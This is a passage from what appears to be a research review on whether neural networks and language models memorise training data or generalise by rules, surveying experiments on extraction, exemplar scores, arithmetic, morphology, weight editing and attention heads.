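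This comparison has the weakness that Das and colleagues identified, because the unseen passages are newer. Articles from 2024 may describe people and events absent from the model's training data, which would make the articles harder for the model to continue even if it had memorised no Wikipedia passages. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the test depends on how closely the two groups match.

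### Recognition without reproduction

A model's failure to reproduce a passage is poor evidence that it never saw it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But even for the text that was easiest to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance that the model would produce the next 50 tokens.

They conclude that recognition and extraction pick up different signals of memorisation. This need not mean two kinds of memory, because recognition depends on how much training raised a passage's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. Suppose training raises it from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-25}$. A comparison with models that never saw the passage can detect this 100,000-fold increase, although nobody will ever see the model write the passage.

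Cooper and colleagues found similar gaps for whole books. They measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, would continue each stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* correctly for 50 tokens, and compared the results with those for a book by the same author published after the model was trained. After they removed the newer book's quotations from older works, stretches covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than anything in the newer book. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no evidence that the model had memorised another novel, *Killer Instinct*, even though it was in the training data.

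One objection is that older books have had more time to attract reviews, summaries and quotations. Training on text about *The Da Vinci Code*, as well as the book itself, could make some of its passages easier for the model to predict.

### Correcting for predictable text

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on a passage makes to a model's performance on it. Measuring it requires no matched passage, but takes a lot of computation because the model must be retrained. To calculate it for 50 short sequences, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time.

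They proposed a cheaper measure, called prior-aware memorisation, that needs only the finished model. Split a sequence into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$. The measure compares the probability of $s$ after its own opening with its average probability after $c$ openings $q_i$ drawn at random from the training data:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}, \qquad P(s)\approx\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)$$

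Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 5% after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 1% after random openings. The ratio is 5, which suggests that the name is simply common. If the model also gives a rare name 5% after that opening, but an average of one in a million after random openings, the ratio is 50,000. A sequence counts as memorised only if the model is reasonably likely to produce it and the ratio exceeds a threshold.

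Tiwari and colleagues applied the measure to LLaMA and OPT, two families of language models, using 5,000 random openings at a time. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that counted as memorised on probability alone failed the new test. About 40% also failed in a collection of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data. This fits Bordt and Pawelczyk's finding that many of the passages they collected, all of which their model could complete, were software licences and other boilerplate.

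The ratio is only a rough substitute for retraining. Across the 50 sequences, its logarithm correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, accounting for about half of the variation. It also corrects only for continuations that are probable whatever the opening. The opening "XI, XII, XIII" makes "XIV, XV, XVI" far more probable than a random opening does, so a model that has merely learned to count in Roman numerals could get a very high ratio. The team used the average ratio for sequences that language models predict easily to set the threshold. This may rule out some such cases, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

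### A language with a known baseline

All these methods estimate how predictable a text would be without memorisation, which researchers can calculate when the language is invented. Wang and colleagues' second miniature language, mentioned at the start, has 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence contains one word from each category. The words from A to E always appear in that order, and the U word comes either before or after them.

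They measured a sentence's cost in bits, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the network gives it. A network that knows nothing treats all 60 words as equally likely at each of the six positions:

$$6\log_2 60 \approx 35.44 \text{ bits}$$

A network that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, has to allow for two positions of the U word and ten choices in each category:

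$$\log_2(2\times 10^6) \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

Knowledge of the grammar can therefore save 14.51 bits per sentence on average, and any further saving on the training sentences counts as memorisation.

Wang and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes on half of the two million possible sentences. At first, the loss on training sentences and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. How the losses changed after that depended on the size of the network. The last column of the table gives the average percentage of training sentences that had a lower loss than a given held-out sentence late in training.

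| Network | Costs late in training | Training sentences that cost less |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 8 numbers per word | Both stay close to 20.93 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| Two layers, 32 numbers per word | Training sentences fall below it, held-out ones rise above it | About 88% |
| Four layers, 64 numbers per word | The same, but much more strongly | Almost 100% |

The last column is effectively an AUC. The loss alone separates training sentences from new ones almost perfectly in the largest network, although it was nearly useless for the OLMo documents. One reason is that every grammatical sentence in this language is equally hard to predict, so differences in difficulty can't hide the effect of training. Another is that the networks had gone through the training data 128 times by the end.

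In this experiment, memorising can reduce the loss on training sentences by only one bit per sentence relative to the grammar baseline. A network that had perfectly memorised its million training sentences would give each a probability of one in a million, which is a loss of 19.93 bits. The loss on held-out sentences has no upper limit, so memorising can raise it by much more than it lowers the loss on training sentences.

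Wang and colleagues conclude that networks generalise from the beginning and memorise later, contrary to a proposal that they start to generalise only once they have no capacity left for memorising. The early fall in both losses supports this conclusion for small networks learning a very regular language. The fall doesn't show how the networks generalised, since comparing new sentences with stored ones might also lower both losses together.

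The calculation works only because the researchers know the grammar exactly, having written it themselves. Suppose they had overlooked that the U word came first in 90% of sentences. A good network would then need an average of 0.47 bits to predict the word's position, instead of one, so it could get 0.53 bits below the supposed limit without memorising any sentences. That is more than half of the largest reduction that memorisation could produce here. Likewise, a language model that predicts its training text better than a linguist's best grammar may simply have learned regularities that the grammar leaves out.

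## Does a network apply a rule or compare with stored examples?

One way to tell whether a network applies a rule or compares with stored examples is to test it on new items for which the two methods would give different answers. This is more direct than testing whether the network recognises training items, which doesn't show how it handles new ones.

Psychologists first needed test items that separate applying a rule from comparing with stored examples when they studied artificial grammars. Knowlton and Squire (1996) acknowledged that their amnesic patients' success fitted both explanations. Vokey and Brooks (1992), in *Salience of item knowledge in learning artificial grammars*, varied grammaticality and similarity to studied strings separately. They measured similarity by counting how many letters differed between a test string and a studied one, and included similar and dissimilar strings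 among both the grammatical and the ungrammatical items. People accepted more of the grammatical strings, but also more of the similar ones.

This seems to show that people use both the grammar and their memory of particular strings. A later reply explained both effects by memory for fragments of two or three letters. Suppose a person has studied MTVX and VXRS. The new string TVXR differs from each of them in all four positions, so by the letter count it is as unfamiliar as possible. Yet all its pairs of neighbouring letters (TV, VX and XR) occur in the studied strings. The person could accept it from memory of these pairs alone, and the experimenter would count this as knowledge of the grammar.

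### Three training sets and one new item

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test that works on people, neural networks and other learning programs. In the paper's illustration, a learner sees coloured shapes called "dax" or "fep", which vary by condition, and must then name a green circle. Colour determines the name and shape is irrelevant.

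| Condition | Daxes | Feps | Answer from a simple rule | Answer from comparison with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | Dax | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner learns more easily. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle and can use only colour. The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles. A learner looking for the simplest rule can then tell that shape doesn't matter, because feps come in both shapes, but a learner that compares the green circle with stored examples finds that it shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps.

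The exemplar score is the accuracy lost by adding the purple circles:

$$\text{exemplar score} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{zero shot}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

This design measures how one learner's answers change with its training data, and the score can fall anywhere between the extremes. It doesn't assume that the learner has two systems, or that two sources of an answer are independent. Both conditions use the same test items, so difficulty can't differ between them, as it can when benchmark questions are altered.

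The size of the score is harder to interpret. Suppose an exemplar model has stored 100 daxes and 100 feps, and each mismatching feature cuts similarity to a fifth. In the zero-shot condition, the green circle's total similarity is 20 to the daxes and 4 to the feps. If the model chooses in proportion to similarity, it answers "dax" 83% of the time. With partial exposure, half the feps are purple circles, so the total for the feps rises to 12 and the model answers "dax" 63% of the time. Its score is only about 0.21, although all its answers come from stored examples. If it always chose the name with the higher total, it would answer "dax" in both conditions and score zero, as a model that applies a rule would.

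### What the score measures

Dasgupta and colleagues checked the score on simple models whose way of generalising they already knew. The items were points on a plane, and only one coordinate determined the category. A linear model, which can only separate the categories with a straight line, scored zero. A Gaussian process, which judges a new point by its similarity to the training points, scored high, and its score rose when they shortened the distance over which points counted as similar. Neural networks scored between the two, and wider ones scored higher than the smallest.

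They also gave the linear model an extra feature, the product of the two coordinates. Its score rose above zero, then returned to zero when they added a penalty that encourages a model to use few features. This model has only a handful of weights and stores no examples. A positive score therefore shows that a learner's decisions depend on more features than necessary, but not that it compares new items with old ones.

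The same reservation applies to their most striking result, from a small recurrent network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which occurs in about half of all reviews and equally often in both kinds. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the positive test reviews that contained it. When half the negative training reviews contained it and no positive ones did, accuracy on those test reviews fell to 30.1%, giving an exemplar score of 0.54.

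A learner that found the test reviews equally similar to two sets of examples would get about half of them right, so the word "film" must have misled the network. One reason is that the network learned "film" much more easily than sentiment. It scored only 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition, where either the word or sentiment would have worked. The word was also a perfectly reliable sign of a negative review in the partial-exposure data, so a network that adds up the evidence from individual words would give it a large weight and fail the test without using any stored reviews.

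Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether such preferences explain the whole effect by training image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of attributes such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". Partial exposure never gave significantly better results than zero shot, and usually gave worse ones. The disadvantage was greater when the irrelevant attribute was easier to learn, but their statistical fit still implied a disadvantage when both attributes were equally easy.

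Extra data can therefore make a classifier worse. In one test, a network's accuracy at identifying blond men as male rose from 60.2% to 75.1% when the team discarded all the training photographs of blond people who were not labelled male. Those photographs linked blond hair to the wrong answer, even though they did not contradict anything the network needed to learn.

In the partial-exposure data, the irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the category. To show that the exemplar score measures more than sensitivity to this correlation, the team trained networks on other data with the same correlation, and the loss almost disappeared. However, in the control data for the photograph experiment, the irrelevant attribute accompanied 82.5% of one category and 25% of the other. That 25% had exactly the combination that the test was supposed to withhold, and these examples would also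 have helped a learner that stores examples. The control shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine the result, but it doesn't establish the cause.

### Examples in the weights and in the prompt

A language model can learn a category during training or from examples in its prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning in small transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each item was a list of numbers, and each half of the list served as one of the two features.

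When the transformers saw the examples during training, they always followed the rule. When they saw the examples in the prompt, they were equally likely to give either label, as if comparing the new item with each example on both features. They had learned to use examples in a prompt from tasks that either strategy could solve.

Chan and colleagues' result for training seems to conflict with that of Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks also learned during training but usually scored above zero. Part of the reason may be that neither half of Chan and colleagues' lists was easier to learn, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues' networks learned "film" much more easily than sentiment. An exemplar score could therefore change with either the network or the features tested.

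Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using colour and shape words in the prompt and nonsense words as labels. The model tended to generalise by colour anyway, so their baseline was its answers to prompts in which neither feature was more informative. Making either colour or shape predictive shifted the answers from this baseline towards that feature. The shift was smaller in a model with seven billion weights, and a model with one billion behaved like a pure exemplar learner.

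Training, as well as size, affects how a transformer generalises from a prompt. A small transformer learned to apply rules to the examples in its prompt when its training tasks required this, so results from 2022 may not hold for models trained on different text.

Later work makes it hard to say that transformers generally learn rules from training and exemplars from prompts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared what language models could infer from the same information when it was in the fine-tuning data and when it was in the prompt. Models that learn a relation through fine-tuning can fail to reverse it. For example, a model trained on "Ann is Ben's teacher" may be unable to say who Ann's pupil is. Models sometimes generalised better when the information was in the prompt, and adding inferences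 of this kind to the fine-tuning data improved the fine-tuned models. The earlier and later results can both be right, because "rule-like" describes ignoring an irrelevant feature in the earlier work and working out what follows from a fact in the later work.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses a more exact comparison, with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that whatever is in the prompt comes from one of the $K$ tasks in the training data. It works out how probable each task is, given the prompt, and averages their predictions:

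$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{next}\mid\text{task }k, \text{prompt})\,P(\text{task }k\mid\text{prompt})$$

The generalising predictor allows for every task that the source of the training tasks could have produced.

A memorising predictor and a generalising predictor can give different predictions from the same coin tosses. Suppose a network has trained on sequences from only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Its prompt contains six heads and four tails from a new coin. The memorising predictor treats this as almost certainly the 80% coin and gives heads a probability of 76% on the next toss. A generalising predictor that assigns equal prior probability to every bias gives 58%. Researchers can then compare the network's output with both figures.

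*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies the method to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When the training data came from a few sources, the network's predictions moved towards those of the memorising predictor. When there were enough sources, the predictions moved sharply towards those of the generalising predictor without first approaching the memorising one. These results show how the network's predictions change, but not how its weights produce them. The network memorises a set of sources here, rather than individual sequences.

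### A hole in the addition table

Another way to test whether a network applies a rule or compares with stored examples is to train it on data that contains nothing close to the test items. Hu, Tang and colleagues (*Case-Based or Rule-Based*, 2024) did this with arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible problems, it answered all the others correctly.

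They then withheld only the 441 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. The model now had over 95% of the problems to learn from, but it failed in the middle of the withheld square while answering correctly near the edges. These failures disappeared when the square was half as wide. Similar failures appeared in four other mathematical tasks, and in the larger models Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

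Teaching the model to write out its working column by column enabled it to solve many of the withheld problems. It still failed in triangular regions of the withheld square, which contained problems such as 47 + 48. The tens column of that problem requires 4 + 4 + 1, and every problem with this step had been withheld. The model could solve 42 + 43 because it had seen 4 + 4 in the units column of other problems. It could therefore combine familiar steps in new ways, but it could not add a carried digit to a sum if it had never seen that step in training.

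A hole is good evidence that a model depends on nearby training problems. Finding no hole would be weaker evidence that the model applies a rule, because it might be comparing problems by something other than numerical closeness, such as their last digits. As with the strings of letters, which training problems count as close depends on how closeness is measured.

Like neural networks, people sometimes fail to extend what they have learned to cases outside the range they trained on. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues in which people learned to classify lines by length and slope, then saw new lines well outside the training range. The same boundary still separated the categories. People extended what they had learned when the boundary was easy to put into words, but not when it combined length and slope in a way that was hard to describe.

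Hu and colleagues' distinction between rules and cases is also a matter of degree. They accept that adding by columns requires remembering single-digit sums, and they call reasoning rule-based if it needs a finite set of such facts that a training set of reasonable size could cover. Column addition needs about 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Memorising every two-digit addition needs 10,000 facts, which a training set of reasonable size could also cover.

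They then put an addition program in the prompt and trained models to quote and follow it line by line. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Most of its errors seem to have been slips in simple operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one. So a model that did not find a general procedure from examples could still follow one it was given. All these models are old by 2026 standards, and how they add is weak evidence of what current models do.

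### Invented words

Hofmann and colleagues could not tell a rule model from an exemplar model when GPT-J turned regular invented adjectives into nouns, because both models predicted the same forms, such as "friquishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are more informative because English is inconsistent in how it turns them into nouns. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the same noun as GPT-J. Each model came in two versions, one that counted each distinct word in the training data once and one that counted every occurrence.

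| Ending | Rule model, each word once | Rule model, each occurrence | Exemplar model, each word once | Exemplar model, each occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why the models differ. Most similar adjectives form nouns in "-ity", and both rule models predicted that ending. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The exemplar model that counted each occurrence therefore predicted "-ness", and so did GPT-J.

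Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms such nouns by analogy with stored words. Their comparison supports this less firmly than they suggest. The best exemplar model matched GPT-J's choice between two endings about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For "-ive", its lead over the rule model that counted each occurrence was not statistically significant. The exemplar model that counted each word once did worst for both endings. The results favour one exemplar model over two rule models, and the method of counting mattered about as much as the difference between rules and exemplars.

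Their second argument concerns real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns such as "selfishness" by rule, it wouldn't need to store them, and their frequency shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when that noun had occurred over 100 times in the training data than when it had occurred ten times or fewer. This was true even for the most regular endings, which is good evidence that GPT-J had retained information about individual regular words. But a network could remember "selfishness" and still apply a rule to "friquish", so the evidence from familiar words doesn't settle how it handles new ones.

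People seem to generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, not from how often each word occurs. The exemplar model that counted each word once matched the majority choice of 22 English speakers on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" adjectives. GPT-4 matched the speakers' choice on only 44% and 40%. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports a similar gap when comparing small transformers with 107 native speakers on invented Spanish verbs.

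Some newer models' responses to invented words look much more rule-based. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 would put "a" or "an" before invented words. Each word was given to the model as an artificial version of the list of numbers it uses to represent a word, rather than as a spelling, and bore little resemblance to any real word's list. Almost all the lists typical of words that begin with a consonant led to "a", and most of those typical of words that begin with a vowel led to "an". But the choice between "a" and "an" is highly regular, so an exemplar model that compared only first sounds would switch in the same way.

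### Similarity that behaves like a rule

An exemplar model can produce the same answers as a rule if it gives the right features enough weight. In the earlier calculation, the model with 100 daxes and 100 feps gave colour and shape equal weight. Suppose it instead learns to give shape no weight, so that only a mismatch in colour cuts similarity to a hundredth. The green circle's total similarity is then 100 for the daxes and 1 for the feps in both the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions. The model answers "dax" 99% of the time in both conditions, so its exemplar score is zero even though it still compares the new item with every stored example.

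Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, looked for a task in which reweighting the original features would not help. The task was to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are currently 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the correct answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns wherever that pattern occurred in training.

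The correct answer for the pattern 111 is 1. Of the stored patterns, the three that differ from it in one cell lead to 0, the three that differ in two cells lead to 1, and the one that differs in all three leads to 0. If patterns that differ in one, two and three cells have weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the total weight is $3w_1 + w_3$ for 0 and $3w_2$ for 1. As long as closer patterns have more weight, the total for 0 is larger and the prediction is wrong. The prediction is wrong for each of the other seven patterns for the same reason.

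A small transformer could nevertheless learn the missing answer, because the training data contained enough indirect information to work it out. The model had to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions as input, so a wrong guess for the withheld pattern caused later errors in cells where training did supply the answer. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded after 50 passes through the data, but 47 of 60 succeeded with longer training on patterns that had failed at first.

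This rules out comparison of the input patterns themselves, but not comparison at a later stage. Gray also applied similarity methods to the internal activity of the successful networks. Comparing the withheld pattern with its nearest neighbours had never given the right answer on the original patterns, but it was right in 72% to 100% of cases when applied to the final layer's activity for a cell and its neighbours. The network had transformed the patterns so that those with the same answer were close together. Gray replies that constructing this representation is itself the computation, so a similarity method that relies on it does not explain the network's success. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks transformers can only compare raw inputs. It also means that the same network may apply a rule at one stage and rely on similarity at another.

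Dasgupta and colleagues see rules and similarity as ends of a continuum. A decision based on one or a few features follows a rule, while one based on all of them relies on overall similarity. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that its defender should show that one mechanism, such as a neural network, could cover the whole range. For daxes and feps, the exemplar model covers that range just by changing the weight it gives to shape.

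Others deny that rules and similarity lie on a single scale. In *Opposites detract*, Marcus (2005) argues that the two don't compete, because people can use either or both at once in the same domain. If networks can do the same, an intermediate exemplar score could come from a mixture of two processes or from one process that uses a moderate number of features.

Bailey (2005), in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, argues that applying a rule and judging similarity are different operations, because a rule examines only the new item while similarity relates it to another item. The distinction is clear, but these tests may not detect it, because they measure which features affect the answer and both operations can use the same features. A network that checks whether an adjective ends in "-ish" would choose the same noun for "friquish" as a network that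 compares the word's last three letters with those of every adjective it has stored.

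## Are memorised and general abilities separable inside a network?

When two ways of answering produce the same behaviour, researchers can look for the difference inside the network by disabling some of its weights or units and seeing which abilities get worse. They still measure those abilities with test scores, so ceiling effects and mismatched measures can mislead them here too.

### Deleting what few texts use

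In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that a language model needs for recitation but not for much else. They ranked parts of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a memorised passage, the loss rises steeply in some directions, because a small change to the weights can spoil the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others has an average of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. A low average can therefore identify weights that matter a lot to very few texts.

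Computing the exact curvature of such a large model is impractical, so the team used an approximation. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs and the gradients (how much the loss would change if each output changed) over about 20 million tokens. They found the main patterns $v_j$ in the inputs, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the main patterns $u_i$ in the gradients, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix then splits into components:

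$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top}Wv_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

A component ranks high if its input pattern is strong across many texts and the loss is sensitive to its output. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, the team kept the highest-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

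They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A model counted as reciting a training passage if it continued the passage for 48 tokens without a mistake.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
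| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Sorting words | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

The curvature edit almost eliminated recitation but left logic intact. Its effects on arithmetic and factual recall were in between. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Factual recall declined most for rare facts. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Frequency may explain part of these differences, as it did in Bullinaria's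 small networks.

Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning, with arithmetic near the memorisation end. Gan and colleagues describe work that used another method and partly supports this. It traced models' abilities back to their training data and found that memorisation was strongest in answering factual questions, while translation and reasoning produced more novel output.

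BalancedSubnet's results make it less certain that arithmetic depends on the same thing as recitation. BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of training passages almost as thoroughly as the other edit and did slightly more damage to the prediction of ordinary text, yet it barely affected multistep arithmetic. If arithmetic and recitation depended on the same thing, both edits should have harmed arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet may have disabled a narrower range of memories, since the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether the model has memorised arithmetic problems or calculates with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

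The curvature edit harmed arithmetic much more than BalancedSubnet did, while BalancedSubnet harmed word sorting more. This is a double dissociation by Shallice's definition, but it would be rash to infer that the model has separate systems for arithmetic and alphabetical sorting.

The scores for recitation and logic are also hard to compare. The team chose passages that the unedited model could recite, so any disturbance could only lower the recitation score. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small losses. If the edited model had an independent 7% chance of getting each token wrong, it would complete only about 3% of the 48-token passages correctly. If every token after the first error were also wrong, nearly three quarters of the average continuation would be wrong, close to the 70% difference that the team measured. The edit also made the tokens of ordinary text about 17% less probable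 on average. A fairer comparison would score single tokens, both in memorised passages and in new text that the unedited model predicted equally well.

An experiment with images avoids this problem. The team gave random labels to 10% of a set of photographs, trained a classifier on the whole set, and then applied the curvature edit. The network gave the random label to 81.6% of the randomly labelled photographs before the edit and 3.5% after it, while the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. General damage to the network can't explain a rise in accuracy, and the scoring was the same throughout.

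But the nearest-neighbour program from earlier sections, which has only one store, could show the same change. When it copies the label of the single nearest photograph, it gives each mislabelled photograph its own wrong label. If it instead takes a vote among the 20 nearest photographs in the same store, the correctly labelled neighbours will usually outvote the wrong label, and wrong labels will also do less harm on new photographs.

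Merullo and colleagues deleted only low-curvature components, so they tested only one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be to delete high-curvature components and check whether recitation survives while general abilities fail. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, also report only one half, though they changed the training objective instead of deleting weights. Across six model designs, increasing a setting that sharpens the objective steadily raised accuracy on training examples, while accuracy on unseen examples stayed stable.

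Curvature is also more informative about a network as a whole than about single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used a related measure, the curvature of the loss as the input changes, to study networks that generate images. This measure helped identify when a network began to memorise, but it did not show how many copies of a particular image the training data contained.

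### Two routes for copying

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of a double dissociation. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier in a text to the current position. Some heads help a model repeat text from its prompt one token at a time, and the team suspected that others copy whole words.

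To find the first kind of head, the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice, stopping partway through the repetition. They then transplanted each head's activity into a run where the first copy was different, and measured how much this raised the probability of the next token in the original sequence. To find the second kind, they used names and words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raised the probability of "ax" before the model had reached "w" was probably carrying the whole word.

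They disabled the top-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their activity with its average over ordinary text. The model then had to copy a list of ten items, translate it into English, or give synonyms or antonyms of its items. The table summarises the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Word-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Failed | Unaffected |
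| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Unaffected | Impaired |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it, changing "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B, with its heads disabled in the same way, rewrote a loop in computer code as a shorter expression that does the same thing. They compare this to a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

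The result for English words reflects redundancy. The model can copy an English word by its spelling or its meaning, so disabling one set of heads leaves the other able to copy it. Similarly, either source of an answer was enough in Jacoby's inclusion test. Someone who tested only English copying, disabling one set at a time, would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Disabling both sets together would test this explanation directly.

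The crossover between nonsense copying and translation is stronger evidence of separability than the curvature edit, because the team disabled equal numbers of heads from each ranking and neither task was simply more fragile than the other. The team also found evidence of what the word-copying heads carry by transplanting their activity. In one test, they took these heads' activity while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Transplanting activity from a different set of heads changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

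The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo 2 7B, disabling word-copying heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the others. Even in Llama 2, the separation was weaker for single-token words, and a few heads seem to do both kinds of copying. Both kinds of head also rely on the rest of the model to read the prompt and produce the answer, so they are closer to components than to independent systems.

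Both routes copy text that is already in the prompt, so neither is a store of training examples. The experiment shows that exact copying can be separated from copying by meaning, but not that memorised training text is separate from general ability.

### One direction with opposite effects

A crossover can also come from changing a single quantity inside a model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, sorted test questions into those that require reasoning and those that require recall. At a given layer, a model's activity while it processes a question is a long list of numbers, $h$. The team averaged these lists over each group of questions and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, $r$. While the model was answering, they shifted its activity along this direction:

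$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ shifts the activity towards that of a typical reasoning question, and a negative $\alpha$ shifts it towards that of a typical recall question. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions, a positive shift raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%, and a negative shift raised its accuracy on recall questions from 41.1% to 48.3%.

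Suppose someone compared two copies of this model, one with a strong positive shift and one with a strong negative shift, without knowing how they differed. The first would do better on reasoning and the second on recall, which is a clear double dissociation even though the copies differ only in $\alpha$. Shallice's argument against a single quantity doesn't apply here, because increasing $\alpha$ improves reasoning and harms recall. On a state-trace plot, the points for a range of strong shifts could lie on one falling curve.

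It is less clear what the direction represents. GPT-4o scored the MMLU-Pro questions for how much reasoning they required, but the team assigned each of the other collections to a single group, counting all the school maths problems as reasoning, for example. The direction might therefore separate kinds of question, whether or not the model had seen them in training. In another test, the team chose 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and the model got 21% of them right after the shift. Because every original answer was wrong, changing the answers could only raise this score.

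Better evidence comes from GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, and its altered version, GSM-Symbolic. Shifting the models towards recall reduced their performance on the altered problems more than on the originals, where a slight shift improved it. Hong and colleagues infer from this that the models had partly memorised the originals. But the altered problems may also be harder, in which case any disturbance could reduce performance on them more. To test whether the direction governs memorisation, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they saw certain problems, then check whether the shift changes the gap in their performance on those problems.

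### Memories that depend on general abilities

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained two copies of a model on almost the same data, starting from a single checkpoint of Pythia, a family of language models from 2023. One copy also saw some new passages many times, and the other never saw them. They examined 2,000 tokens from passages that the first copy had memorised, and found that the second copy could predict about a quarter of them without having seen the passages.

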